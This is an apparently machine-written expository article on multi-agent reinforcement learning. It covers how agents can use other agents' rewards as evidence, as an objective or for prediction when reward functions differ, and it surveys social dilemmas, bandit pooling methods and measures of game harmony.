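# Learning from other agents' rewards when reward functions differ

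## Rewards, games and three uses of another agent's reward

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent can be a character in a video game, a trading program or a warehouse robot. After each action, the agent receives a number called a reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Its reward function determines the reward for each combination of situation, action and result. Agents in the same environment can have different reward functions.

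An agent that learns alongside others may be able to observe their rewards. Suppose a warehouse robot sees another robot collecting high rewards in the north aisle. It could go there itself, count the other robot's success as its own, or plan around the other robot's likely return to the aisle tomorrow. Researchers have built learning methods on each of these responses. Many of the methods assume that the robots' reward functions are roughly alike, but the kind of similarity they assume depends on the response.

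### Markov games and independent learners

The usual model for a single agent is the Markov decision process. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

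A Markov game extends this setting to several agents. They share one changing state s, each picks an action, and the joint action **a** (everyone's choices together) determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent i then receives its own reward Rᵢ(s, **a**), which can depend on what the other agents do. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) brought the model from game theory to reinforcement learning. Until then, a learning agent's model of the world could represent other agents only as parts of the environment with fixed behaviour.

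Markov games fall into three kinds, depending on how the agents' reward functions relate. In a cooperative game, all agents have the same Rᵢ. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero. The rest are mixed-motive games, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Nearly all the difficulties arise in mixed-motive games.

The simplest way to learn in a Markov game is to ignore that it is one. An independent learner learns from its own reward alone and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained such agents with Q-learning, in which each agent keeps an estimate Qᵢ(s, a) of how much reward will follow from an action and corrects it after every step:

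Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + η [ rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a) ]

Here η is the step size, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The only reward in the formula is rᵢ. Other agents affect the learner only through the experience they generate, which keeps changing because they are learning too. The guarantee that Q-learning finds the best policy in a fixed environment therefore no longer applies.

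### Three small games

Most of what can go wrong appears in games with a single state where each player chooses once. The numbers in the table are rewards.

| Game | Choices | Both take the first | Both take the second | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | cooperate or defect | 3 each | 1 each | defector 5, cooperator 0 |
| Stag Hunt | hunt or forage | 4 each | 2 each | forager 3, hunter 0 |
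| Matching Pennies | heads or tails | matcher +1, opponent −1 | matcher +1, opponent −1 | matcher −1, opponent +1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has exactly one, mutual defection, although both players would earn more by cooperating. The Stag Hunt has two equilibria in which the players do not randomise, one where both hunt and one where both forage. Matching Pennies has no such equilibrium, because one player always wants to switch. In its only equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability one half.

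A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma fits this definition. Leibo and colleagues use a broader one, which requires at least one of two motives for defecting, greed or fear. Greed means that exploiting a cooperator gives a higher reward than mutual cooperation (5 against 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma), and fear means that mutual defection gives a higher reward than being the lone cooperator (1 against 0). Their definition therefore also covers the Stag Hunt, which has fear without greed.

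If the other player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with probability p, cooperation earns 3p on average and defection earns 1 + 4p. Defection earns more for every value of p, so two independent learners both move toward it. In the Stag Hunt, if the other player hunts with probability p, hunting earns 4p on average and foraging earns 2 + p, so hunting is better only when p is above two thirds. Untrained players who choose at random hunt with probability one half, and at that rate foraging earns 2.5 and hunting earns 2. Two independent learners can therefore settle on foraging, even though hunting together would be best for both. In Matching Pennies, each player can exploit any habit the other forms.

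### Cleanup and Harvest

In a matrix game, an agent can cooperate with a single move, but in most real dilemmas it must first learn a long course of behaviour. Two grid-world video games have become the standard tests of whether agents can learn to cooperate in this way. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) describes the versions that most later work follows. Five agents move about a grid, each seeing only a 15-by-15 window of it. An agent receives a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Every agent also has a fining beam. Firing it subtracts 1 from the agent's own reward, and a hit subtracts 50 from the target's.

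In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that gets its water from a separate river. Waste builds up in the river until it covers 40% of the surface. Apples appear more slowly as the waste increases, and stop appearing at 40%. Each episode starts just past that level, so no agent can eat until one goes to the river and cleans it, which gives no reward. Once a few agents are cleaning, any other agent gets the most reward by staying in the field.

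In Harvest, agents only have to leave some apples uneaten to keep more growing. An eaten apple can grow back only if other apples remain within a distance of two. On each step, the probability is 0.05 with three or more apples in that range, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one, and 0 with none, so a patch with no apples left stays bare until the episode ends. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) is a large suite of such games, and its version of Cleanup has seven players. The paper points out that an agent on its own has no reason to take the last apple of a patch until the episode is nearly over. When others are present, it has a reason to take the apple sooner, because another agent may eat it first.

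*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) reports this in the original form of Harvest. A lone agent learned to harvest almost optimally. Groups of independent learners did rather well at first, when they wandered at random. As they became good at finding apples, the harvest collapsed, at its lowest, to less than half of what they had gathered by acting at random. It recovered only when the agents learned to knock each other out of play for 25 steps with a time-out beam. This raised the harvest by leaving fewer agents picking apples, which is hardly cooperation.

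Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) later measured this failure in *SocialJax*. They trained agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, first on each agent's own reward and then on a common reward. In Cleanup, the mean return was 0 with own rewards and 970 with the common one; in the open version of Harvest, it was 67 and 420. They also plotted what an agent earns by cooperating or defecting for each number of cooperators around it. The incentive to defect in Cleanup was greed, because apples need at least three cleaners and, beyond that number, an agent earns more by leaving the cleaning to others. In Harvest it was fear, as in the Stag Hunt. A single defector was enough to ruin the open map for everyone, but an agent surrounded by cooperators earned more by cooperating too.

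Delayed consequences also make both games harder. An agent gets the reward for an apple immediately, but the lost regrowth appears many steps later and affects the whole group, so the agent has difficulty learning the connection by trial and error. Hughes and colleagues treat this as a second obstacle, separate from the conflict of interest.

More capable agents still have this problem. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on versions of both games with hidden rules. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. Every team eventually exhausted the orchard in the Harvest version, including the team of the strongest model, which described the dilemma correctly in its own notes.

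### How reward functions can differ

Every agent in Cleanup and Harvest gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) writes this rule as a single function R applied to each agent's own observation, action and next observation. The agents still have different reward functions in the Markov game, because R₁ gives a reward when agent 1 eats and R₂ when agent 2 does. Rewarding each agent for its own consumption by the same rule is enough to produce all the conflict just described.

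Agents can also value the same events differently. In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) gave each of 24 agents a favourite berry colour. A berry of that colour was worth a reward of 2, and any other berry was worth 1. Berries ripened faster when more of them shared a colour, and agents could replant them. All the agents therefore gained from agreeing on one colour, but they preferred different ones. The same event can even have rewards of opposite sign for different agents. In Coins, a two-player game in the Melting Pot suite, picking up a coin of the other player's colour gives the collector a reward of 1 and the other player a reward of −2.

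Finally, agents may receive rewards for different events. The suite's Predator-Prey games reward predators for catching prey and prey for finding food. A prey animal that copied a successful predator would learn nothing about where the food is.

These differences don't determine whether two agents are in conflict, because agents with identical tastes compete for the same scarce berries, while agents with different tastes may never interfere with each other. How to measure agreement between reward functions depends on what an agent intends to do with the other's reward.

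### Evidence, objective, prediction

An agent can treat another agent's reward as evidence about which actions would bring it reward. This is social learning in the ordinary sense: improving one's own choices by observing what others do or the rewards they get. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) gives the example of fish that find food in unfamiliar water by swimming toward clusters of fish already eating. In terms of the update rule above, rⱼ helps to estimate Qᵢ. The agent is still maximizing only its own reward, but it needs less exploration to do so.

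An agent can instead include the other's reward in its own objective. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) borrow a distinction from social psychology between the "given matrix", the payoffs in the rules of the game, and the "effective matrix", the payoffs as a player values them. If a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma adds the other's reward to its own at full weight, the environmental rewards, those set by the game, stay the same, but the effective matrix changes. Mutual cooperation is now worth 6 to that player, a lone defection by either side 5, and mutual defection 2, so cooperating is the better choice whatever the other does.

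The agent can also use another agent's reward to predict that agent's behaviour and work out how to change it. If cooperating with a partner benefits the agent only when the partner expects something in return, it helps to know what the partner wants. Some methods give other agents rewards for useful behaviour. Others, known as opponent shaping, choose actions based on what other agents will learn from them. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies opponent shaping to the Melting Pot version of Harvest. Its agents defected at first but came to cooperate with each other, while ordinary PPO agents always defected.

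The literature does not always distinguish these three uses. Chelărescu extends "social learning" to algorithms by which agents change one another's rewards, so the term covers both a fish following a shoal and an agent paying a bribe. He also observes that most work on incentives assumes a population of near-identical agents. The distinctions matter much more when agents' reward functions differ.

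### Two foragers with different tastes

Suppose two foragers have tastes like those in the berry experiment. The red forager gets a reward of 2 from a red berry and 1 from a blue one, and the blue forager gets the reverse. The north patch has only blue berries and the south patch has only red ones. The red forager has visited neither patch, but it can see the blue forager getting 2 per berry in the north and 1 per berry in the south.

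If the red forager uses the blue forager's rewards purely as evidence of which patch is better, it goes north and earns 1 per berry when it could have earned 2. The inference fails because the two foragers rank the patches in opposite orders. If the blue forager were replaced with a second red one, the observed rewards would correctly indicate the south patch, but the two foragers would be competing for the same berries. This kind of evidence requires the agents to agree about which option is better, and competitors can do so. The scale of the rewards hardly matters, since rewards of 20 and 10 would indicate the same patch as 2 and 1.

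Suppose instead that the red forager adds the blue forager's reward to its own, and that it finds a blue berry which either of them could eat. Eating it adds 1 to the sum and leaving it for the blue forager adds 2, so the red forager leaves it. If the two had the same taste, giving the berry away would not raise the sum. This use of another agent's reward therefore doesn't require similar tastes, but it does require both rewards to be in a common unit. If the blue forager's rewards came in as 20 and 10, the red forager would give up even its favourite red berries, with no sign that the blue forager enjoys them any more than before.

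A red forager can use the blue forager's reward to predict its behaviour, without copying it or caring about it. If the red forager sees that the blue forager gets more reward in the north, it can expect the blue forager to go there and go south to have a patch to itself. It could also get to the north patch first and let the blue forager in only in exchange for red berries. Either plan works only if the observed reward is the one that actually drives the blue forager's behaviour. Prediction can help even when the two agents' interests are completely opposed. In Matching Pennies, a player who can predict the other wins every round. Common interest is necessary only if one agent is to influence the other in a way that benefits both, because there must then be an outcome that both prefer to what they would otherwise get. Trading red berries for blue is such an outcome, but Matching Pennies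 has none.

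## Other agents' rewards as evidence about what would pay oneself

The red forager went to the wrong patch because it treated the blue forager's rewards as if they were its own. Ignoring another agent's rewards would often be just as wrong, since two agents in the same environment usually have something in common. How much weight the learner should give the other agent's rewards depends on how much the two agents' rewards for the same option tend to differ, and on how often the learner has already tried that option itself.

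### What another agent's trials are worth

Suppose a learner wants to know θ, the average reward it would get from an option. Each time it tries the option, it receives θ plus random noise with variance σ², so the average of n trials has an error variance of σ²/n. Another agent tries the same option m times with equally noisy results, but its average reward is θ + d. The learner doesn't know d, only that such differences have mean zero and variance τ² across options.

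The average of the other agent's rewards can miss θ because of noise, which contributes σ²/m to the error variance, and because of d, which contributes τ². To find the number k of the learner's own trials that would be equally accurate, set σ²/k equal to τ² + σ²/m. This gives

k = σ² / (τ² + σ²/m) = m / (1 + mτ²/σ²)

As m grows, the noise term disappears but τ² stays. However often the other agent tries the option, its data are therefore worth at most σ²/τ² of the learner's own trials. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, the limit is four trials, and the other agent's data approach it quickly:

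| Trials by the other agent | 1 | 4 | 10 | 100 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth in the learner's own trials | 0.8 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4 |

The most accurate estimate weights each average by the inverse of its error variance, so the other agent's average gets a weight of k/(n + k). A learner that has never tried the option should rely entirely on the other agent's average. After four trials of its own, it should give that average at most half the weight, and after 36 trials, at most a tenth.

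If τ = 0, then k = m, and the learner should pool the two sets of trials as if they were all its own. If τ is large compared with σ, it can ignore the other agent. With σ = 1 and τ = 2, unlimited data from the other agent are worth a quarter of one of the learner's own trials.

Watching more agents raises the limit, but not indefinitely. Suppose all the agents' values vary independently around a common average. If the difference between two agents' values has variance τ², each agent's value deviates from the average with variance τ²/2. Unlimited data from infinitely many agents would reveal the average exactly, but not the learner's own deviation from it, so watching them is worth at most 2σ²/τ² of the learner's own trials, or eight in the example.

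Medical statisticians face the same problem when they use results from adults to support a small trial in children. *Dynamically borrowing strength from another study through shrinkage estimation* (2018) describes a simple approach, first proposed by Pocock, that adds a variance for the difference between the two sources, as τ² does here. In *Bounds for the weight of external data in shrinkage estimation*, Röver and Friede (2020) showed that the weight of the new study has a lower bound, and concluded that fears of outside data overwhelming it are largely unwarranted. A learner that underestimates τ loses some of this protection.

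### When pooling does harm

Harmful transfer, often called negative transfer, means that a learner does worse with another agent's data than it would have done without them. Simple pooling can cause it. If the learner treats all n + m trials as its own, its expected squared error is

σ²/(n + m) + [m/(n + m)]² τ²

If the learner used only its own trials, the expected error would be σ²/n. Pooling therefore increases the error when 1/n + 1/m is less than τ²/σ². In the example, where τ²/σ² is a quarter, pooling makes no difference when both agents have made eight trials, and increases the error when both have made more. A learner with only two trials of its own gains on average from pooling any amount of the other agent's data, because 1/n alone is a half, which is more than a quarter. The same data can thus help a beginner and harm an experienced agent. With the weights derived above and the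 right value of τ, the expected error is always smaller than with the learner's own data alone.

### Negative and zero correlation

So far the other agent's value has been a noisy copy of the learner's own. More generally, the two agents' values can have any correlation ρ between −1 and 1. Suppose each agent's values have mean zero and variance s² across options. If the learner knows that an option is worth v to the other agent, it should expect the option to be worth ρv to itself, and the remaining variance is (1 − ρ²)s².

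Because this expression contains ρ squared, the sign of the correlation does not affect how much the learner finds out. If ρ = −1, the other agent's worst option is the learner's best, and the learner can work out its own rewards exactly from the other agent's. If ρ = 0, the learner's expectation is zero whatever v is, and the learner remains as uncertain as before. The red forager could therefore have found its best patch from the blue forager's rewards alone if it had known that their tastes were opposed. It could have learned this only from options that both had tried or from other knowledge of the blue forager's tastes.

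The benefit falls quickly as the correlation weakens. At a correlation of 0.6 or −0.6, perfect knowledge of the other agent's values removes 36% of the learner's initial variance, and at 0.1 it removes 1%. Ashton and Sollich (2012), in *Learning curves for multi-task Gaussian process regression*, derived the same limit for agents that learn whole functions. Gaussian process regression estimates an unknown function from noisy samples, assuming that nearby inputs have similar values. When a learner has examples only of another function, whose correlation with its own is ρ, its average error can't fall below 1 − ρ² times its starting value. Once it has many examples of its own function, the other examples help even less. For very smooth functions, they then make a real difference only if ρ is close to 1.

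### People with similar but not identical rewards

Most experiments on human social learning have given the observer and the demonstrator the same payoffs. In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024) designed a task in which the payoffs differ by a controlled amount. The task, called the socially correlated bandit, is a version of the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know.

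Each participant had a grid of 121 tiles and made 14 choices per round, receiving the chosen tile's reward each time. Neighbouring tiles had similar rewards, so one good tile suggested others nearby. Participants played in groups of four, each on a separate grid, and saw one another's choices and rewards. The researchers generated the four grids from a common parent and kept only sets in which every pair had a correlation within 0.05 of 0.6. The good regions therefore mostly coincided, but the best tile usually differed between players. The instructions described the players as scientists sampling alien oceans, each for a different salt, so they did not compete.

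Witt and colleagues compared four models of how a player might choose. The asocial learner uses Gaussian process regression on its own results. It measures the similarity of two tiles x and x′ by their distance, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how far a result generalises. From the rewards y at the tiles it has tried, it estimates a mean and a variance for every tile:

m(x) = kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

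v(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ kₓ

Here K contains the similarities among the tried tiles, kₓ contains those between x and each tried tile, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The learner gives each tile an upper confidence bound score, UCB(x) = m(x) + β√v(x), and chooses tiles with probability proportional to exp(UCB(x)/κ). A larger β makes the learner favour uncertain tiles more, and a larger κ makes its choices more random.

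The three social models add the other players' results at different stages. Decision biasing changes only the final choice probabilities:

π = (1 − g) π_ind + g π_soc

The individual policy π_ind comes from the asocial model, π_soc is proportional to how many other players chose each tile on the previous trial, and g is the weight on copying. What the others earned plays no part. Value shaping uses their rewards to correct the value of the tile they chose:

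V(x) = V_ind(x) + b [V_soc(x) − V_ind(x)]

If another player earned more from a tile than the learner expected, the tile's value rises, but the values of its neighbours stay the same. In social generalization, the other players' results enter the regression, so they also affect the values of nearby tiles. For these results, the model replaces the noise variance σ² with σ² + σ²_soc. If σ_soc is zero, the learner treats other players' rewards as its own, and if σ_soc is very large, it ignores them.

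Social generalization is close to the weighting rule derived above, with σ²_soc in place of τ². But it treats the gap between two players as fresh noise on every observation, so many observations of one tile would average the gap away and the limit of σ²/τ² would not apply. This probably matters little with three partners and 14 choices. The added noise can weaken the effect of another player's reward but not reverse it, so the model can't exploit a negative correlation.

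How well a social strategy works depends on what everyone else does, because copying helps little when nobody explores. Witt and colleagues therefore let the models compete in evolutionary simulations. Random groups of four simulated players played a round, and the highest scorer in each group entered the next generation, sometimes with changed parameters or a different model. After 500 generations, every population contained only social generalizers, even those that had started without any. Their social noise had settled at a little over 3, so taking other players' rewards at face value was not the best strategy. In further simulations, social generalization remained the best model down to a correlation of 0.2 between players' rewards. It tied with value shaping when two players had identical rewards and one was an expert.

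In the first experiment, 128 people played eight rounds at a correlation of 0.6. They searched closer to another player's last tile when that player had earned more, though their own rewards had a stronger effect. Their chance of choosing a tile next to the other player's also rose with that player's reward, about twice as fast as their chance of copying the exact tile. Only social generalization predicts this pattern. In a formal model comparison, it had a probability of about 0.98 of being the model that best described the participants.

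People still used the others' rewards less than they should have. Among the participants whom social generalization described best, the fitted social noise averaged 12.55, compared with an optimum of 3.29 in the simulations. The exact size of the shortfall is uncertain because the optimum comes from populations of simulated players that evolved together, but participants in this group with lower social noise earned more, which also suggests that people underused the others' rewards. Witt and colleagues suggest that people may save mental effort by relying on their own results and turning to others only when they have found nothing promising themselves.

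A repeat of the experiment with 156 people kept the same instructions but reduced the correlation to 0.1. The asocial model described behaviour best, with a probability of 0.999. The participants were right to ignore one another, since they could learn almost nothing from each other's rewards. The result also makes it unlikely that the instructions alone led people to use social information in the first experiment. In both experiments, participants saw fully revealed example grids before they began, so they could judge how similar the rewards were.

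In a further experiment, 132 people alternated between group rounds and rounds in which they saw only their own grid. They earned more in the group rounds and were less drawn to uncertain tiles, so the other players' results partly replaced their own exploration. Witt and colleagues leave open whether people can use negative correlations, and how they would treat a group in which some members have more similar tastes than others.

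### Pooling with a known limit on the difference

An agent in a bandit problem has to make the same judgement. The usual measure of its performance is regret, the reward it loses over T rounds compared with always choosing its best arm. When all agents have identical rewards, they need to exchange very little to reduce regret. *Social Learning in Multi Agent Multi Armed Bandits* (Sankararaman, Ganesh and Shakkottai, 2019) studies n agents that face the same K arms and occasionally recommend an arm to one another without sharing any rewards. If Δ is the gap between the best arm and the next best, an agent on its own has regret of order (K/Δ) log T. Because the best arm for one agent is the best for all, recommendations reduce the factor K to about K/n + log n.

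Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Bandit Learning Through Heterogeneous Feedback Aggregation*, removed the assumption of identical rewards. Their example is a group of robots, each learning which mental exercises suit one person with dementia. There are M players, and for every arm the average rewards of any two players differ by at most ε. The players share all their choices and rewards. The algorithm, RobustAgg, estimates an arm's value to a player as λ times the player's own average plus (1 − λ) times the average of everyone else's rewards. The margin of error around this estimate is

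F(λ) = C √(λ²/n + (1 − λ)²/m) + (1 − λ)ε

where n and m are the numbers of trials by the player and by the others, and C depends on T. The square root measures the noise, which more data reduce, and the last term is the largest possible bias from using other players' rewards. For each arm, the algorithm picks the λ that makes F smallest, adds the margin to the estimate, and then chooses the arm with the highest total.

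Here ε takes the place of τ, but it is a worst case rather than an average. Under the variance rule, the weight on another agent's data shrinks but never reaches zero. In RobustAgg, it reaches zero once the player has tried an arm often enough. The margin at λ = 1 is C/√n, and when this falls below ε, the formula gives the smallest margin at λ = 1, however much data the others have.

The algorithm helps most with arms that are clearly bad. Wang and colleagues call an arm subpar if it falls short of some player's best arm by more than 5ε. Such an arm must then fall short by more than 3ε for every player, so even data that may be off by ε are enough to rule it out. If the players learned separately, each would have to discover this alone, and their combined regret from the arm would be of order

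Σₚ (log T)/Δₚ

where Δₚ is the arm's shortfall for player p. With RobustAgg, the whole group's regret from the arm is of order

(log T)/Δ_min + MΔ_min

where Δ_min is the smallest of these shortfalls. If every arm but one is subpar, total regret falls by nearly a factor of M. For arms that are not subpar, the bound is of the same order as for separate learning. In total, the guarantee is therefore never worse than that of separate learning by more than a constant factor, even when the players have nothing useful to tell one another.

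Wang and colleagues tested a less cautious version in simulations with 20 players, 10 arms and ε = 0.15. It had less regret than separate learning when six or eight arms were subpar, and did about as well when none were. They also tested players that pooled all their data as if their rewards were identical. Even with eight subpar arms, these players' regret could grow almost in proportion to the number of rounds. The two remaining arms were close enough that the better one could differ between players, and players who pool all their data can keep choosing the wrong one indefinitely.

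RobustAgg must be given ε in advance, and choosing a large value to be cautious limits how much players gain from sharing data. Suppose that all the players have identical rewards and that one of two arms is better by δ. If an algorithm must also work when players' rewards differ by four times δ or more, sharing data can't reduce its regret by more than a constant factor. The other arm might be better for one particular player, and only that player's own trials can show whether it is.

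The problem is worse when ε is unknown. Wang and colleagues proved that any algorithm whose average regret per round goes to zero on every problem of this kind can do little better than separate learning on a large class of them, however similar the reward functions are. Their variant for unknown ε tries several values at once. It can still benefit from similarity when most arms are subpar, but its worst-case guarantee is weaker by a factor of √K.

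### Deciding whom to follow without seeing rewards

Other agents' rewards are often private. *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning* (Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees other agents' choices but not their rewards. The learner doesn't know whether the others are competent or share its goals, and can judge them only by its own experience.

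The learner summarises this experience as a Thompson sampling policy, π_TS, which gives each action the probability that it is the best one, according to the learner's results so far. From the other agents' recent choices it also estimates a policy π̂ᵢ for each agent i. For every agent, it then looks for the policy π that minimises a quantity called free energy:

F(i, π) = c D(π‖π_TS) + H(π) + D(π‖π̂ᵢ)

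D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and H is entropy, a measure of randomness. The policy should thus agree with the learner's own experience, be decisive, and resemble what agent i does. The constant c sets the weight of the learner's own experience. The solution is to choose each action a with probability proportional to π_TS(a) π̂ᵢ(a)^(1/c), and the free energy is then −c log Zᵢ, where

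Zᵢ = Σₐ π_TS(a) π̂ᵢ(a)^(1/c)

The learner follows the solution for the agent with the lowest free energy, or its own Thompson sampling policy if its own free energy is the lowest. Suppose that c = 0.5 and that the learner's experience gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of being the best:

| Agent | Zᵢ | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| always chooses A | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| the learner itself | 0.35 | 0.52 |
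| chooses at random | 0.11 | 1.10 |
| always chooses C | 0.10 | 1.15 |

The learner follows the agent that always chooses A. The learner already favoured A, and the other agent's consistency makes it commit to A sooner. It does not need to know what that agent earned or why it chose A. Mirzaei and colleagues prove that, if c is between 0 and 1 and every action keeps a small probability of being chosen, the learner eventually finds the optimal policy.

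In the simulations, most of them with ten arms, the learner soon fell back on its own Thompson sampling when the only other agent chose at random or always picked the worst arm. Two earlier methods, OUCB and TUCB, assume that other agents choose better than chance on average. TUCB did better than the new method when the other agent always picked the best arm, but performed poorly when no other agent was relevant. In another test, the learner watched three agents that were still learning. Each had a different set of three actions, and only one set contained the learner's best action. The new method benefited from watching them during the first 200 trials, but the earlier methods did not.

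When none of the other agents' best actions is best for the learner, the method can follow one of them for a while before the learner's own experience corrects it. It also makes no use of an agent that reliably picks the worst arm, although such an agent is as informative as a strong negative correlation. Mirzaei and colleagues suggest learning which actions to avoid as an extension. The bad companions in these tests follow fixed rules, and an agent that deliberately misleads its observers would be a different problem.

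### Learning from experts with other goals

In a bandit, a learner only has to find a good option, but when success takes a long sequence of actions, it may need another agent to show it what is possible. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) placed novices alongside experts in a game called Goal Cycle. Agents earn a reward of 1 for each tile they visit in the right order and lose 1.5 for a mistake, but the tiles look alike and nothing shows the order. An agent's colour changes from red to blue as it collects rewards, so the novices can see who is doing well.

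Novices trained with PPO alone learned nothing from the experts. They visited one tile, which always gave a reward, and then stopped. PPO adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the rewards the agent itself receives, and watching an expert brings none. Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the novices to predict what they would see next, which forced them to represent what the experts were doing. Most of these novices eventually did better than the experts. They waited while an expert incurred the penalties for finding the right order, and then followed it.

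These novices and experts all had the same reward function, so following a successful expert was always sensible. Ndousse and colleagues named experts with different goals as a matter for future work. Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, took up this case by separating what happens in the environment from how much each agent values it. They write an agent's reward as

R(s, a) = Φ(s, a) · w

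Φ is a list of features that all agents share, and w is a list of weights that expresses one agent's preferences. For the foragers, the features would be red berries eaten and blue berries eaten, with weights of (2, 1) for the red forager and (1, 2) for the blue one. A policy's successor features Ψ are the discounted totals of each feature that an agent can expect from following it. Multiplying these totals by w gives the policy's value to an agent with those weights.

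A learner can therefore use its own preferences to value another agent's behaviour. The red forager would see that the blue forager collects blue berries in the north and red ones in the south. By the red forager's own weights, a blue berry is worth 1 and a red berry 2, so it would go south. In the method of Filos and colleagues, the learner sees only states and actions, so it has to infer the features and the other agents' weights from behaviour. At each step, it takes the action with the highest value to itself under any of the policies it knows, including its own.

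They tested this in a driving simulator. When the other cars had the same goal as the learner, plain imitation was fastest, and their method came close. When the other cars stood still and their behaviour was irrelevant, imitation failed, while their method did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method clearly outperformed all the alternatives when the drivers differed in their preferred speed, lane and following distance, as they do on real roads.

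Filos and colleagues also derived a bound on how much a learner can lose by choosing among demonstrated policies. Apart from estimation errors, the loss is at most

[2/(1 − γ)] φ_max minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖

where φ_max is the largest size the features can take and wⱼ are the weights of demonstrator j. The minimum means that one demonstrator with similar preferences is enough, however different the rest may be. Even opposed preferences needn't be an obstacle once the learner knows the features. In a game with coloured coins, the researchers changed which colours paid and which cost the learner. When both colours that had paid now cost it, the method scored −0.4 out of a possible 1 before it had any experience of the change. After a single episode it scored 1, while an imitation method still scored −1 and reached 1 only by the hundredth episode.

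## What it means for reward functions to be roughly aligned

The correlation ρ in the bandit problems compares what the same option is worth to two agents, but it does not measure whether they are in conflict. The players in the Prisoner's Dilemma could correctly learn from each other that defecting gives them a higher reward, even though each player's best outcome is the other's worst. Researchers have proposed several measures of agreement between rewards in a game, but these measures do not all rank the three small games in the same order.

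### Correlation across outcomes

Zizzo (2000), in *Game Harmony*, proposed correlating the two players' payoffs across all outcomes of the game. If a and b are their payoffs, the measure is

r = Cov(a, b) / (σₐ σ_b)

where σₐ and σ_b are the standard deviations. It equals 1 when the payoffs always rise and fall together and −1 in a zero-sum game such as Matching Pennies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one player's payoffs are 3, 0, 5 and 1 while the other's are 3, 5, 0 and 1, which gives r = −0.69. The Stag Hunt comes out at −0.03, as if the hunters' interests had nothing to do with each other, although both like the same outcome best.

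Zizzo counts every outcome because equilibrium payoffs alone may not show that players' interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 1 at equilibrium, so you can't tell from those payoffs that they disagree. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) give another reason in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. They want a measure of agreement that does not change with the players' capability, which partly determines which outcome occurs.

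The correlation helps predict how often people cooperate. In *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games* (Zizzo, 2004), simple measures of this kind had correlations of 0.56 to 0.96 with cooperation rates, depending on the set of games and the definition of cooperation. *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 x 2 games* (Zizzo and Tan) explained around half the variance in mean cooperation rates.

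But the measure gives every outcome the same weight, including those that no sensible player would bring about. Take a game in which both players get 10 if they cooperate and nothing if they defect, while a lone defector gets 11 and the cooperator gets 8. The correlation is 0.88, mostly because mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Each still gains by defecting against a cooperator, which is not true in the Stag Hunt. The correlation also depends on how the actions are listed. If each hunter has two identical ways of hunting, the outcome in which both hunt appears four times in the table, and the correlation in the Stag Hunt rises from −0.03 to 0.18.

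### Splitting a game into common interest and conflict

A two-player game with payoffs A and B also splits into a part in which the players always get the same and a part in which one gains what the other loses:

C = (A + B)/2 and D = (A − B)/2

The first player's payoff is C + D and the second's is C − D. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) credits Kalai and Kalai with observing that every game splits in exactly one such way. In the table, the first number is C and the second is D.

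| First player, second player | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate or hunt, same | 3 and 0 | 4 and 0 |
| cooperate or hunt, defect or forage | 2.5 and −2.5 | 1.5 and −1.5 |
| defect or forage, cooperate or hunt | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| defect or forage, same | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

In the common part of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating is better by 0.5 against a cooperator and by 1.5 against a defector. In the zero-sum part, defecting is better by 2.5 in both cases, which outweighs the common interest. Matching Pennies has no common part.

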